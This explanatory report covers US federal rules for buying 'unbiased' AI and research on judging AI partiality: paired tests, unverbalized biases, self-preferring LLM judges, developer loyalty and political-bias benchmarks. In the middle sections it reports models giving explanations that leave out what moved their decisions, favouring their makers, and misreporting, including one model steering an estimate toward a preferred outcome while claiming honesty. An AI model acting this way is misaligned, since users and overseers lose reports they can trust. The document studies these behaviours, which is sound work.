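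For every purchase, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data (often called a *card*), guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for:

- the system prompt and the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired political questions
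- scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions
- any training done abroad and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator
- any changes made by a reseller

OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

Agencies have applied these rules in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that requires contractors to test for ideological bias, using paired questions where feasible, and to give the department summary results on request. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that fails to correct a violation. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the principles into contracts. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon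 issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, but each part of the Pentagon can adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for many agencies, mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its October 2026 clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts. They must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias.

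### Whether the documents could show neutrality

Most of the documents on the minimum list have little to do with neutrality. An acceptable use policy covers what customers may do with a model, and a user guide explains how to use it. A card could contain useful test results, but Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB set no minimum level of detail. She points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes its training data only as diverse datasets from the public internet, partners, users and others, and that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Neither card, as she describes it, would help someone check whether the model had learned mainly from one side.

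The additional documents are better evidence. A system prompt could reveal a partisan instruction, and paired questions test directly for the kind of influence that Gert's definition rules out. Hickok's main objection is that vendors assess themselves. The memorandum doesn't mention independent evaluation, although an earlier OMB memorandum requires it when agencies buy AI systems. Users' complaints usually go only to the vendor.

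Self-assessment weakens the evidence even if the vendor publishes nothing false. Suppose that a neutral model passes 90 per cent of reasonable bias tests and a slanted one passes half, that the results of different tests are independent, and that an observer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either. How much a pass should change her mind depends on who chose the tests:

| What the observer learns | Her confidence that the model is neutral |
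|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The vendor ran five tests and published one that the model passed | 51% |
| An outsider chose one test in advance, and the model passed | 64% |
| An outsider chose five tests in advance, and the model passed all five | 95% |

A slanted model would pass at least one of five tests 97 per cent of the time, so a single pass that the vendor selected is almost no evidence of impartiality. An agency could avoid much of this problem by demanding the result of every test the vendor ran, though it would still have to trust the vendor to hand them all over.

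Agencies can also run tests themselves. GSA's October clause reserves the government's right to test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". An earlier draft would have let the government do so without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Agencies have good reason to keep test questions secret, since companies can train their models to do well on familiar ones. But if a vendor failed a secret test, neither the vendor nor the public could tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the test.

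Government testing replaces the vendor's interest in the result with the government's. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations warned in August that undefined standards and government benchmarks could let an administration pressure developers to suit its politics. GSA cut back the standards before issuing the clause, and some of these critics welcomed the change. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still objects that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

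For example, the reader who supports voter identification laws might call the chatbot's sentence about the rarity of impersonation unsolicited ideological content, while the reader who opposes them would call it a relevant fact. The Energy Department's clause could support either reader, because it requires accurate outputs but also forbids a model from disadvantaging any viewpoint by default. An accurate statement that impersonation is rare disadvantages the view that it is common. Even complete documents would show only how the vendor had resolved that conflict.

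An agency official who has the system prompt and a full set of paired tests has good evidence about some kinds of partiality. A member of the public who doubts the model may have none, because vendors have to give the documents to the agency, but OMB does not require anyone to publish them. Publication would give the same evidence to outsiders, who could improve on it by choosing further tests.

This is much less certain to persuade committed opponents. The government's approval could even make some of them more suspicious. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the stronger warning to Democrats included a photograph of Altman with President Trump at the White House. Democrats might see a certificate of neutrality from Trump's administration as another sign of ties to Trump, although nobody in the experiment saw one.

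## Whether the system's own account of its reasons is evidence

Someone who can't get a vendor's documents can still ask the system why it gave a particular answer. Chatbots readily explain their answers, and many write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer. These passages give the system's *stated reasons*. Its *operative reasons* are the features of the input that change the output. An accusation of partiality is about operative reasons, because Gert's definition concerns what influences a decision, not how the decision-maker describes it.

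A paired test can show what affects a system's decisions without relying on the system's explanation of them. Suppose an employer uses a model to decide whom to interview. A researcher submits each of 1,000 applications twice, once under the name Daniel and once under Danielle, and changes nothing else.

| | Danielle invited | Danielle rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel invited | 440 | 20 |
| Daniel rejected | 60 | 480 |

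The model invites Daniel 46 per cent of the time and Danielle 50 per cent. The two decisions differ for 80 applications, and Danielle does better in 60 of them. If the name made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Yet none of the 2,000 explanations mentions gender. The model writes that four years' experience is too little for the job when it rejects Daniel, but that it is a solid foundation when it invites Danielle. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would be satisfied with it.

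Even the researcher can't tell which invitations depended on the name, because models often give different answers to the same question, and 20 applications had the opposite result. The test therefore shows a pattern across applications without identifying the cause of any single rejection.

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, found a similar mismatch in two older OpenAI models. In an interview, GPT-3.5 wrote that "gender should not influence immigration decisions". The researchers also had each model choose between two imaginary immigrants 10,000 times. Their estimates imply that, between a man and a woman who were otherwise identical, GPT-3.5 would admit the woman 58 per cent of the time and GPT-4 63 per cent. The figure for people in an earlier version of the experiment was 53 per cent.

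### Influences that explanations leave out

A researcher who runs a paired test has to think of gender before testing for it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step too. They looked for *unverbalized biases*, meaning features that shift a model's decisions although the model seldom cites them as reasons. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Software groups similar applications and picks 30 varied examples. A language model reads these, without seeing any decisions, and suggests features that might matter.
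2. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes it. Another model discards features whose two versions differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides the original applications. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its answers, the procedure drops that feature.
4. The model then decides both versions of each application. Where the two decisions differ, the software checks again whether the reasoning cites the feature, and applies the same 30 per cent limit.
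5. A statistical test checks whether the differences favour one version more than chance would explain. The more features there are, the stronger the evidence has to be. The procedure adds applications until the evidence is strong enough, success looks hopeless or the applications run out.

The researchers applied this to job, loan and university applications, using seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

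| Task | Models with an unverbalized gender bias | Models with an unverbalized race or ethnicity bias | Other unverbalized biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Spanish fluency (1 model) |
| Loans | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), religion (1) |
| University admissions | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every race or ethnicity bias favoured the minority group. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

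The procedure seems able to find real biases, since it detected 34 of the 40 that the researchers secretly instructed a model to apply. The individual estimates are less certain, because a third had margins of error that included zero and some rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. A bank might defend its system's preference for fluent English, but it would have trouble doing so if the system never mentioned that preference.

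Having few unverbalized biases also doesn't mean that a model is impartial. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in university admissions, largely because it mentioned applicants' demographics so often that the procedure dropped most of the features. It could have been as biased as the other models and more open about it.

Explanations are equally incomplete when a language model judges what other models write. Researchers now use such judges widely, including in tests of political balance. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked six older models to pick the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a date or a fact about the author, then swapped the labels. The table shows how much the swap changed two judges' verdicts on 100 pairs of stories.

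| Labels | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 16 points towards 2025 | 71 points towards 2025 | 0% |
| Human author or language model | 16 points towards human | 25 points towards human | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | 8 points towards educated | 65 points towards educated | 1.5% |
| Old or young author | 8 points towards old | 29 points towards old | 0% |
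| Female or male author | 2 points towards female | 6 points towards female | 0% |
| Black or white author | 0 points | 4 points towards Black | 0% |

Some judges mentioned the author's education more often when explaining their verdicts on answers to factual questions. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 76 per cent of its reasons for those verdicts, but in only 13 per cent for stories, where the education label moved its verdicts by 74 points.

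The shifts for gender, by contrast, were small and went in different directions for different models, so Marioriyad and colleagues concluded that the judges did not systematically rely on it. This doesn't contradict the gender biases in hiring and loans, because the experiment rules out a gender effect as large as the effect of education, but not a small one. If swapping the gender labels changed ten verdicts out of 100 in no consistent direction, the net shift could still reach 6 points by chance, which is as large as any effect Arcuschin and colleagues found with many more cases.

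None of the six judges ever mentioned the author's gender in their explanations, and none mentioned the author's age when judging stories. Age consistently affected their verdicts and gender apparently did not, but someone who read only the explanations could not have told which one mattered.

### When a model judges its own answers

A model's account of its reasons matters most when the model has something at stake, as when it grades its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. There were two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without knowing which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven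 gave it.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own by 2.94 places, Claude Opus 5 by 0.97 and Qwen 3.8 27B by 0.32. Differences in answer quality can't explain this, because each comparison holds the answer fixed. The models also can't all be right about their own answers, because the places in a ranking of eight average 4.5, and these results imply that the models placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

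The measured bias depends on whether the judges rank the answers or score them. Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher but gave them lower scores. Doctors have not finished their blind review of the answers, so it isn't yet clear whose rankings are closest to expert opinion.

Other researchers have found that some models mark their own work down. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 large language model (LLM) judges on answers that two other models had scored as about equal in quality. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that a judge may pick its own wrong answer just because the question is hard, so researchers should check how often the judge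 picks an equally poor answer from another model.

It is also debatable whether a model is partial if it favours its own answers without recognising them. A model that likes long, orderly answers will write them and then rank them highly. If it would rank the same text just as highly whoever wrote it, its verdict does not depend on who gains. The model is then like Gert's umpire, who likes low-scoring games, in a match where one team has better pitchers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, revealing the models' names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, which suggests that most of it comes from shared taste. A company that used its own model to compare itself with competitors would still benefit from the bias.

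Changing only the label on a text is a better test of partiality in Gert's sense. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges did not know whose work they were grading. When the work was labelled, judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's, whoever had produced it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a file of answers that all came from one model but carried different models' names. Anthropic's Claude Code scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 higher than those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents' reports to the user mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the scores. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not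 in Codex.

### Loyalty to the developer

A model may also favour the company that made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that telling a model which system it is shifts its preferences towards that system's maker. When researchers told models they were "Kingo", an invented system, the models came to prefer its equally fictitious developer, Ramp AI.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about their makers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Other models scored how favourable each response was to the company in the story. Some stories are worse than others and some models are more favourable in general, so the researchers adjusted for both to isolate the extra favour that a company's models showed to that company. On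 their scale, 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable to its own maker and always entirely unfavourable to the other companies.

| Company | Extra favour towards itself | Evidence of partiality |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | No |

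The effect is about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 points for OpenAI on the scorers' five-point scale. A user would be unlikely to notice either in a single conversation. For each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial, which may mean that companies are reducing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

Finke and Casper could not establish the cause. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, either on purpose or by accident (for instance, by training them on its employees' writing). Or a model might develop the tendency without being trained toward it.

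Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the chance that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI, although they had favoured it in the news test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimate.

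In these results, a company's promise of fairness was no sign that its model was impartial. All four companies whose models were partial had published commitments to truth-seeking, fairness or reducing bias. Among the other three, Finke and Casper found a comparable statement only from Meta. Seven companies are too few to support a general conclusion.

### How much a claim of impartiality is worth

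A biased system and an unbiased one can both claim to be unbiased, so the claim does little to show which of them made it. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of impartiality after the claim = odds before × P(claim | impartial) / P(claim | partial)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how likely the system is to make the claim if it is impartial with how likely it is to make the claim if it is partial. If impartial and partial systems would both make the claim almost every time, the ratio is close to 1 and the claim barely changes the odds. Asking again doesn't help, because a system that makes the claim once will probably repeat it whether or not it is true.

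The ratio is closer to 1 for some models than for others. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it would send money to a bad cause, or the reverse. A model that ignored this information would give an estimate that favoured the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the good cause about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

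Gemini 3.1 Pro and some Qwen models often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good side, while Claude models often denied it. In one case, the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and worked down through 48 and 41 million to 36 million, while insisting that the estimate was honest.

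Suppose that an observer initially thinks a system is equally likely to be partial or impartial, and that an impartial system claims to be impartial 98 per cent of the time and otherwise admits to bias. The value of its words then depends on how often a partial system would confess:

| | Partial system admits bias 5% of the time | Partial system admits bias 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a claim to be impartial | 0.98/0.95 = 1.03 | 0.98/0.40 = 2.45 |
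| Confidence that it is impartial, after the claim | 51% | 71% |
| Confidence that it is partial, after an admission | 71% | 97% |

A system's claim to be impartial is evidence if the system usually admits its biases. But an observer has to know how often it admits them, and can learn that only by finding its biases in some other way, such as through paired tests. The developer could also change that rate through further training.

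The table also supports the common view that an admission against interest deserves more weight than a denial. An admission carries weight because an impartial system would seldom make one, whether or not a model has interests in the way a person does. Admissions can still mislead. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled answers to factual questions by the author's race, Qwen3-235B mentioned the label in 46 per cent of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 25 per cent, but neither model's verdicts shifted by more than 3 points. In the bubble test, Claude warned that a conflict of interest might bias the estimate but did not say that it had.

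### Checking the explanation

The argument is weaker against specific explanations than against general claims of impartiality. Suppose a model writes that it rejected Daniel because he had only four years' experience. If that is true, the model should also reject Danielle with four years and may well accept Daniel with ten. A paired test can check both predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of slightly different cases, most of them about health, money or employment. Other models predicted how the tested model would decide the second case in a pair, with and without reading its explanation of the first decision. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. If the predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without an explanation, for instance,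 closing 30 per cent of the gap would raise that to 79 per cent. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations that a different model wrote for the same answer, so they seem to contain some self-knowledge.

Training can increase this self-knowledge. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) compared the weight GPT-4o reported giving each feature of a choice with the weight its choices implied. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 after the model was trained to describe its own decisions.

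But explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where they closed only 6 per cent of the gap. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across all topics, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. An explanation can therefore be good evidence of how a model usually behaves and still be wrong about the decision that a party is contesting.

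*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests of this kind don't suit models' explanations of themselves. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and even asking it for an explanation can change its answer. This is a good reason not to rely on a single pair, such as the one about the car. Such variation is less of a problem across many pairs, because random changes should favour each side about equally. Randomness also explains only part of the failure. Mayne and colleagues calculated that someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have closed 78 per cent of the gap, whereas the model's explanations closed 36 per cent.

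People are also unreliable when they explain their own reasons. An employer who prefers Danielle may sincerely believe that experience decided the matter. This is a reason to trust human explanations less, not to trust a model's more, though it can seem unfair to dismiss a model's explanation while accepting a human judge's. Courts already avoid relying on people's explanations where they can. For example, Kaya won his case in Strasbourg without any evidence of what the judge had been thinking. An outside auditor with access to a model can change the defendant's name and have the model decide the case afresh thousands of times, which is impossible with a judge because nobody can make a judge forget the case.

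## Why tests of political even-handedness give different verdicts

Developers, academics and journalists now use thousands of prompts to test chatbots for political bias, and their results can seem to conflict. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent for even-handedness in one test, but in another test, 80 per cent of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments. These results can both be correct because the tests used different tasks and different definitions of bias.

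### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A pair might consist of a request for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and a request for one defending the Republicans'. A model is even-handed on a pair if it helps with both requests in similar depth and offers evidence of similar strength. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Anthropic separately reports how often models refuse and how often their answers acknowledge opposing views.

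Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The conditions differed slightly, since Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives newer scores from the same test, again with a Claude model as the grader. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent, compared with 94.9 for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent.

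OpenAI scores each answer on its own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
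- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found about 30 per cent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions. But scoring each answer separately can miss unequal treatment that only a comparison of two answers would reveal.

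OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses to real users show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 10 per cent of the political ones.

### Tests by outsiders

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let members of the public decide what counts as slant. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on 180,126 judgements by 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of anonymous answers. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted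 and Google's Gemini models the most neutral. The hostile media effect can't explain the Democrats' ratings, since it would have led them to see a slant towards Republicans. But readers who agree that an answer sounds left-leaning may be reacting to a fact that one party likes to cite.

The Washington Post reused these questions in June 2026, telling each model to answer in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya (which Gab markets as a conservative model), 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

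Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations with experts, used editorial standards instead. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals define neutrality with a flowchart that first sorts prompts by type. For example, a neutral response to a loaded question corrects the false premise, while a neutral response to a request for a one-sided speech provides the speech. The researchers tuned AI judges to match experts' verdicts, then had them apply the flowchart to answers to 3,135 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83.0 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 82.2, GPT-5.5 74.8 and Grok 4.3 70.1.

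Among GPT-5.5's failures with a clear direction, 15.5 times as many leaned left as right. But only a quarter of its answers failed, so at most 24 per cent of all its answers leaned left.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for subtler differences in framing. They paired topics such as gun control and gun rights, or Islam and Christianity, and gave the model the same instruction about each. When asked to attack each religion, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined a blanket attack on Islam and offered narrower criticisms. A judge model compared the answers in each pair for 38 techniques, such as selective evidence or caveats for one side only. GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent for consistent framing. It scored 90 per cent when the same researchers ran Anthropic's public prompts.

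The largest of these tests took place in Sweden before the September 2026 election. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) requested 148,302 Swedish texts from six models by combining 107 policy proposals, 77 writing tasks and three wordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text as for, against or neutral towards the proposal. When the prompt was neutral, GPT wrote balanced texts at least half the time on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok did so on 9. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that the study showed no clear preference for any party.

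The party comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, 1 or 2, and each model's as an average between −2 and 2. A model that was neutral on everything would score 0, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's opinions. It would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest opinions, whatever they were. The "neutral" prompts were not all neutral (one asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro), which may help to explain why no model mostly opposed any proposal. The researchers had not yet finished checking the classifications against human coders.

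A Danish study used a different task and reached a different verdict. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots tend to favour certain centrist or left-of-centre parties when someone asks how to vote. A model can write balanced texts about policies and still lean towards a party when it has to choose one.

### The verdicts on GPT side by side

| Test | Model and task | What counts as bias | Grader | Result |
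|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, questions in US English | Any of five faults in one answer | GPT-5 thinking | About 30% less bias than earlier models |
| Anthropic | GPT-5, paired requests on US politics | Unequal help for the two sides | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% even-handed |
| Polarization Research Lab | OpenAI's models by May 2025, 30 US topics | Slant that readers perceive | 10,007 Americans | Seen as the most slanted |
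| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Anthropic's public prompts | Unequal help for the two sides | GPT-5.5 | 90% even-handed |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, paired topics | Unequal framing | GPT-5.5 | 38% consistent |
| Wilde and colleagues | GPT-5.5, news and politics with web search | Breach of experts' standards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.8% neutral |
| Schaul | GPT-5.5, US questions, 30-word answers | Arguments for one side only | A reporter | 80% left-only |
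| Bruinsma and colleagues | GPT Chat Latest (May 2026), Swedish writing tasks | One-sided text from a neutral prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 proposals |

To find out why two results differ, someone has to change one thing at a time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the Post's test that did this:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
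|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

The prompts account for most of the Post's result. Of the 64-point fall for GPT-5.5, 18 points came from dropping the word limit, 28 from dropping the other instructions and 18 from dropping the fringe questions. One of the Post's instructions was not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have led the models to argue for one side, but the tests of individual instructions were too small to confirm this.

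This supports the developers' replies to the Post. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, and ordinary use usually leaves more room for context. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, which would be unsurprising if they ran the questions under ordinary conditions. But people sometimes want short answers, and GPT-5.5's short answers left out one side much more often than the other.

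The definition of bias can matter just as much. In the rerun's last row for GPT-5.5, other models rescored 95 answers by stricter standards. They found that 15.8 per cent of the answers gave the left's arguments alone, 72.6 per cent showed at least some preference for them, and 67.4 per cent were left of centre overall. Only 10.5 per cent of all 95 were solidly left, so most of the left-of-centre answers leaned only moderately. OpenAI could cite the 15.8 per cent and a conservative critic the 72.6 per cent, and both would be describing the same answers accurately.

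Changing the *grader* made little difference when the categories were simple. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Post's reporter on 178 of 180 labels. Graders disagree more when they have to judge how seriously an answer treats an argument.

The models themselves also differ. With the prompts and the grader fixed, scores in Anthropic's test ranged from 66 to 97 per cent. Gemini came first or nearly first in Anthropic's test, the public's ratings, the Post's test and NewsBench, although these covered different versions of it. Grok's results were less consistent. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent in Anthropic's test, while Phan and colleagues gave Grok 4.3 only 53 per cent on the public prompts. The model may have become less even-handed, but the grader and settings also changed. Grok 4.3 gave more left-only than right-only answers in the Post's test, but its directional failures in NewsBench leaned right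 4.2 times as often as left.

### The same issue in another language

Changing the language of a prompt can reverse a model's apparent slant. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, asked four older models to write about 60 political issues in English and Chinese. Half the issues concerned China and half the United States. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the answers, after the researchers had checked it against human judgements in both languages. On the Chinese issues, the shares of favourable and unfavourable answers were:

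| Model | English prompts: favourable / unfavourable | Chinese prompts: favourable / unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% / 33% | 31% / 18% |
| Llama-3.3 | 12% / 40% | 22% / 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% / 34% | 38% / 15% |
| Qwen-3 | 13% / 27% | 39% / 11% |

All four models were more often critical than favourable when prompted in English, but three of them, including one from OpenAI, were more often favourable when prompted in Chinese. Across all 60 issues, the language of the prompt affected the answers slightly more than whether the developer was American or Chinese, although the developer's country mattered more on many American issues.

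Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave the Political Compass, a popular political quiz, to eight models in 14 languages, and varied details such as the instructions and the order of the options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format significantly changed their positions.

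OpenAI says that early results show the same main kinds of bias across regions. That could be true even if the direction of the bias changes. For example, a model could cover China one-sidedly in both English and Chinese but favour opposite sides. An even-handedness score from English prompts is therefore poor evidence about what a Chinese-speaking user will read.

### A model that grades its maker's models

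Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5. Models often favour their own answers when ranking responses, so critics have reason to suspect the scores.

Anthropic's best defence is that its own models did not score highest. It also had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92 per cent of pairs. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time. According to the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed them because that answer did not do what the user had asked.

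The check makes gross favouritism unlikely, but it can't settle close comparisons. If two graders disagree about 8 per cent of a model's pairs, and the disagreements all go the same way, the model's score differs by 8 points between them, which is more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 5-point lead over GPT-5. Two graders from different companies may also share preferences that people don't, and their agreement would then be weak evidence of how an answer looks to a voter.

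A model that grades itself can still get a low score. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge, and it gave itself 38 per cent for framing. Using a rival's model as the grader would not fix the bigger problem that a company testing its own model chooses the definition of even-handedness. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in roughly the sense that its test measures. OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers that it had written to its own standard of objectivity. A neutral grader who applied either company's standard faithfully would still reward that company for meeting it.

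### When the evidence is not symmetrical

Paired tests assume that the two sides deserve similar treatment, which suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts. Suppose a tester asks a model for evidence that voters often impersonate others at the polls, and separately for evidence that they rarely do. If there are few recorded cases, an honest model can't offer equally strong evidence for both claims, yet Anthropic's grader checks for evidence of similar strength. The model could score better by overstating the weaker evidence or understating the stronger, which would create false balance.

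The Post's test had the same difficulty. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, and the scoring counted this as balance. The LessWrong post objects that most Republicans would reject conquest too, so an answer opposing it does not indicate a left-wing slant.

The rerun dropped such questions by keeping only those on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule favours popular mistakes, as does dividing an answer's space among views according to how many people hold them. The rule could also exclude a sound minority view.

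Developers can reply that their tests take facts into account. Anthropic tells Claude to stay accurate on every topic, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions alone. Each reply depends on somebody deciding which views are legitimate or which questions are settled. Forum's flowchart at least makes that decision a separate step, sorting factual questions from questions of value before applying a standard. But the full flowchart is proprietary, so a critic can't check how it classifies a disputed question.

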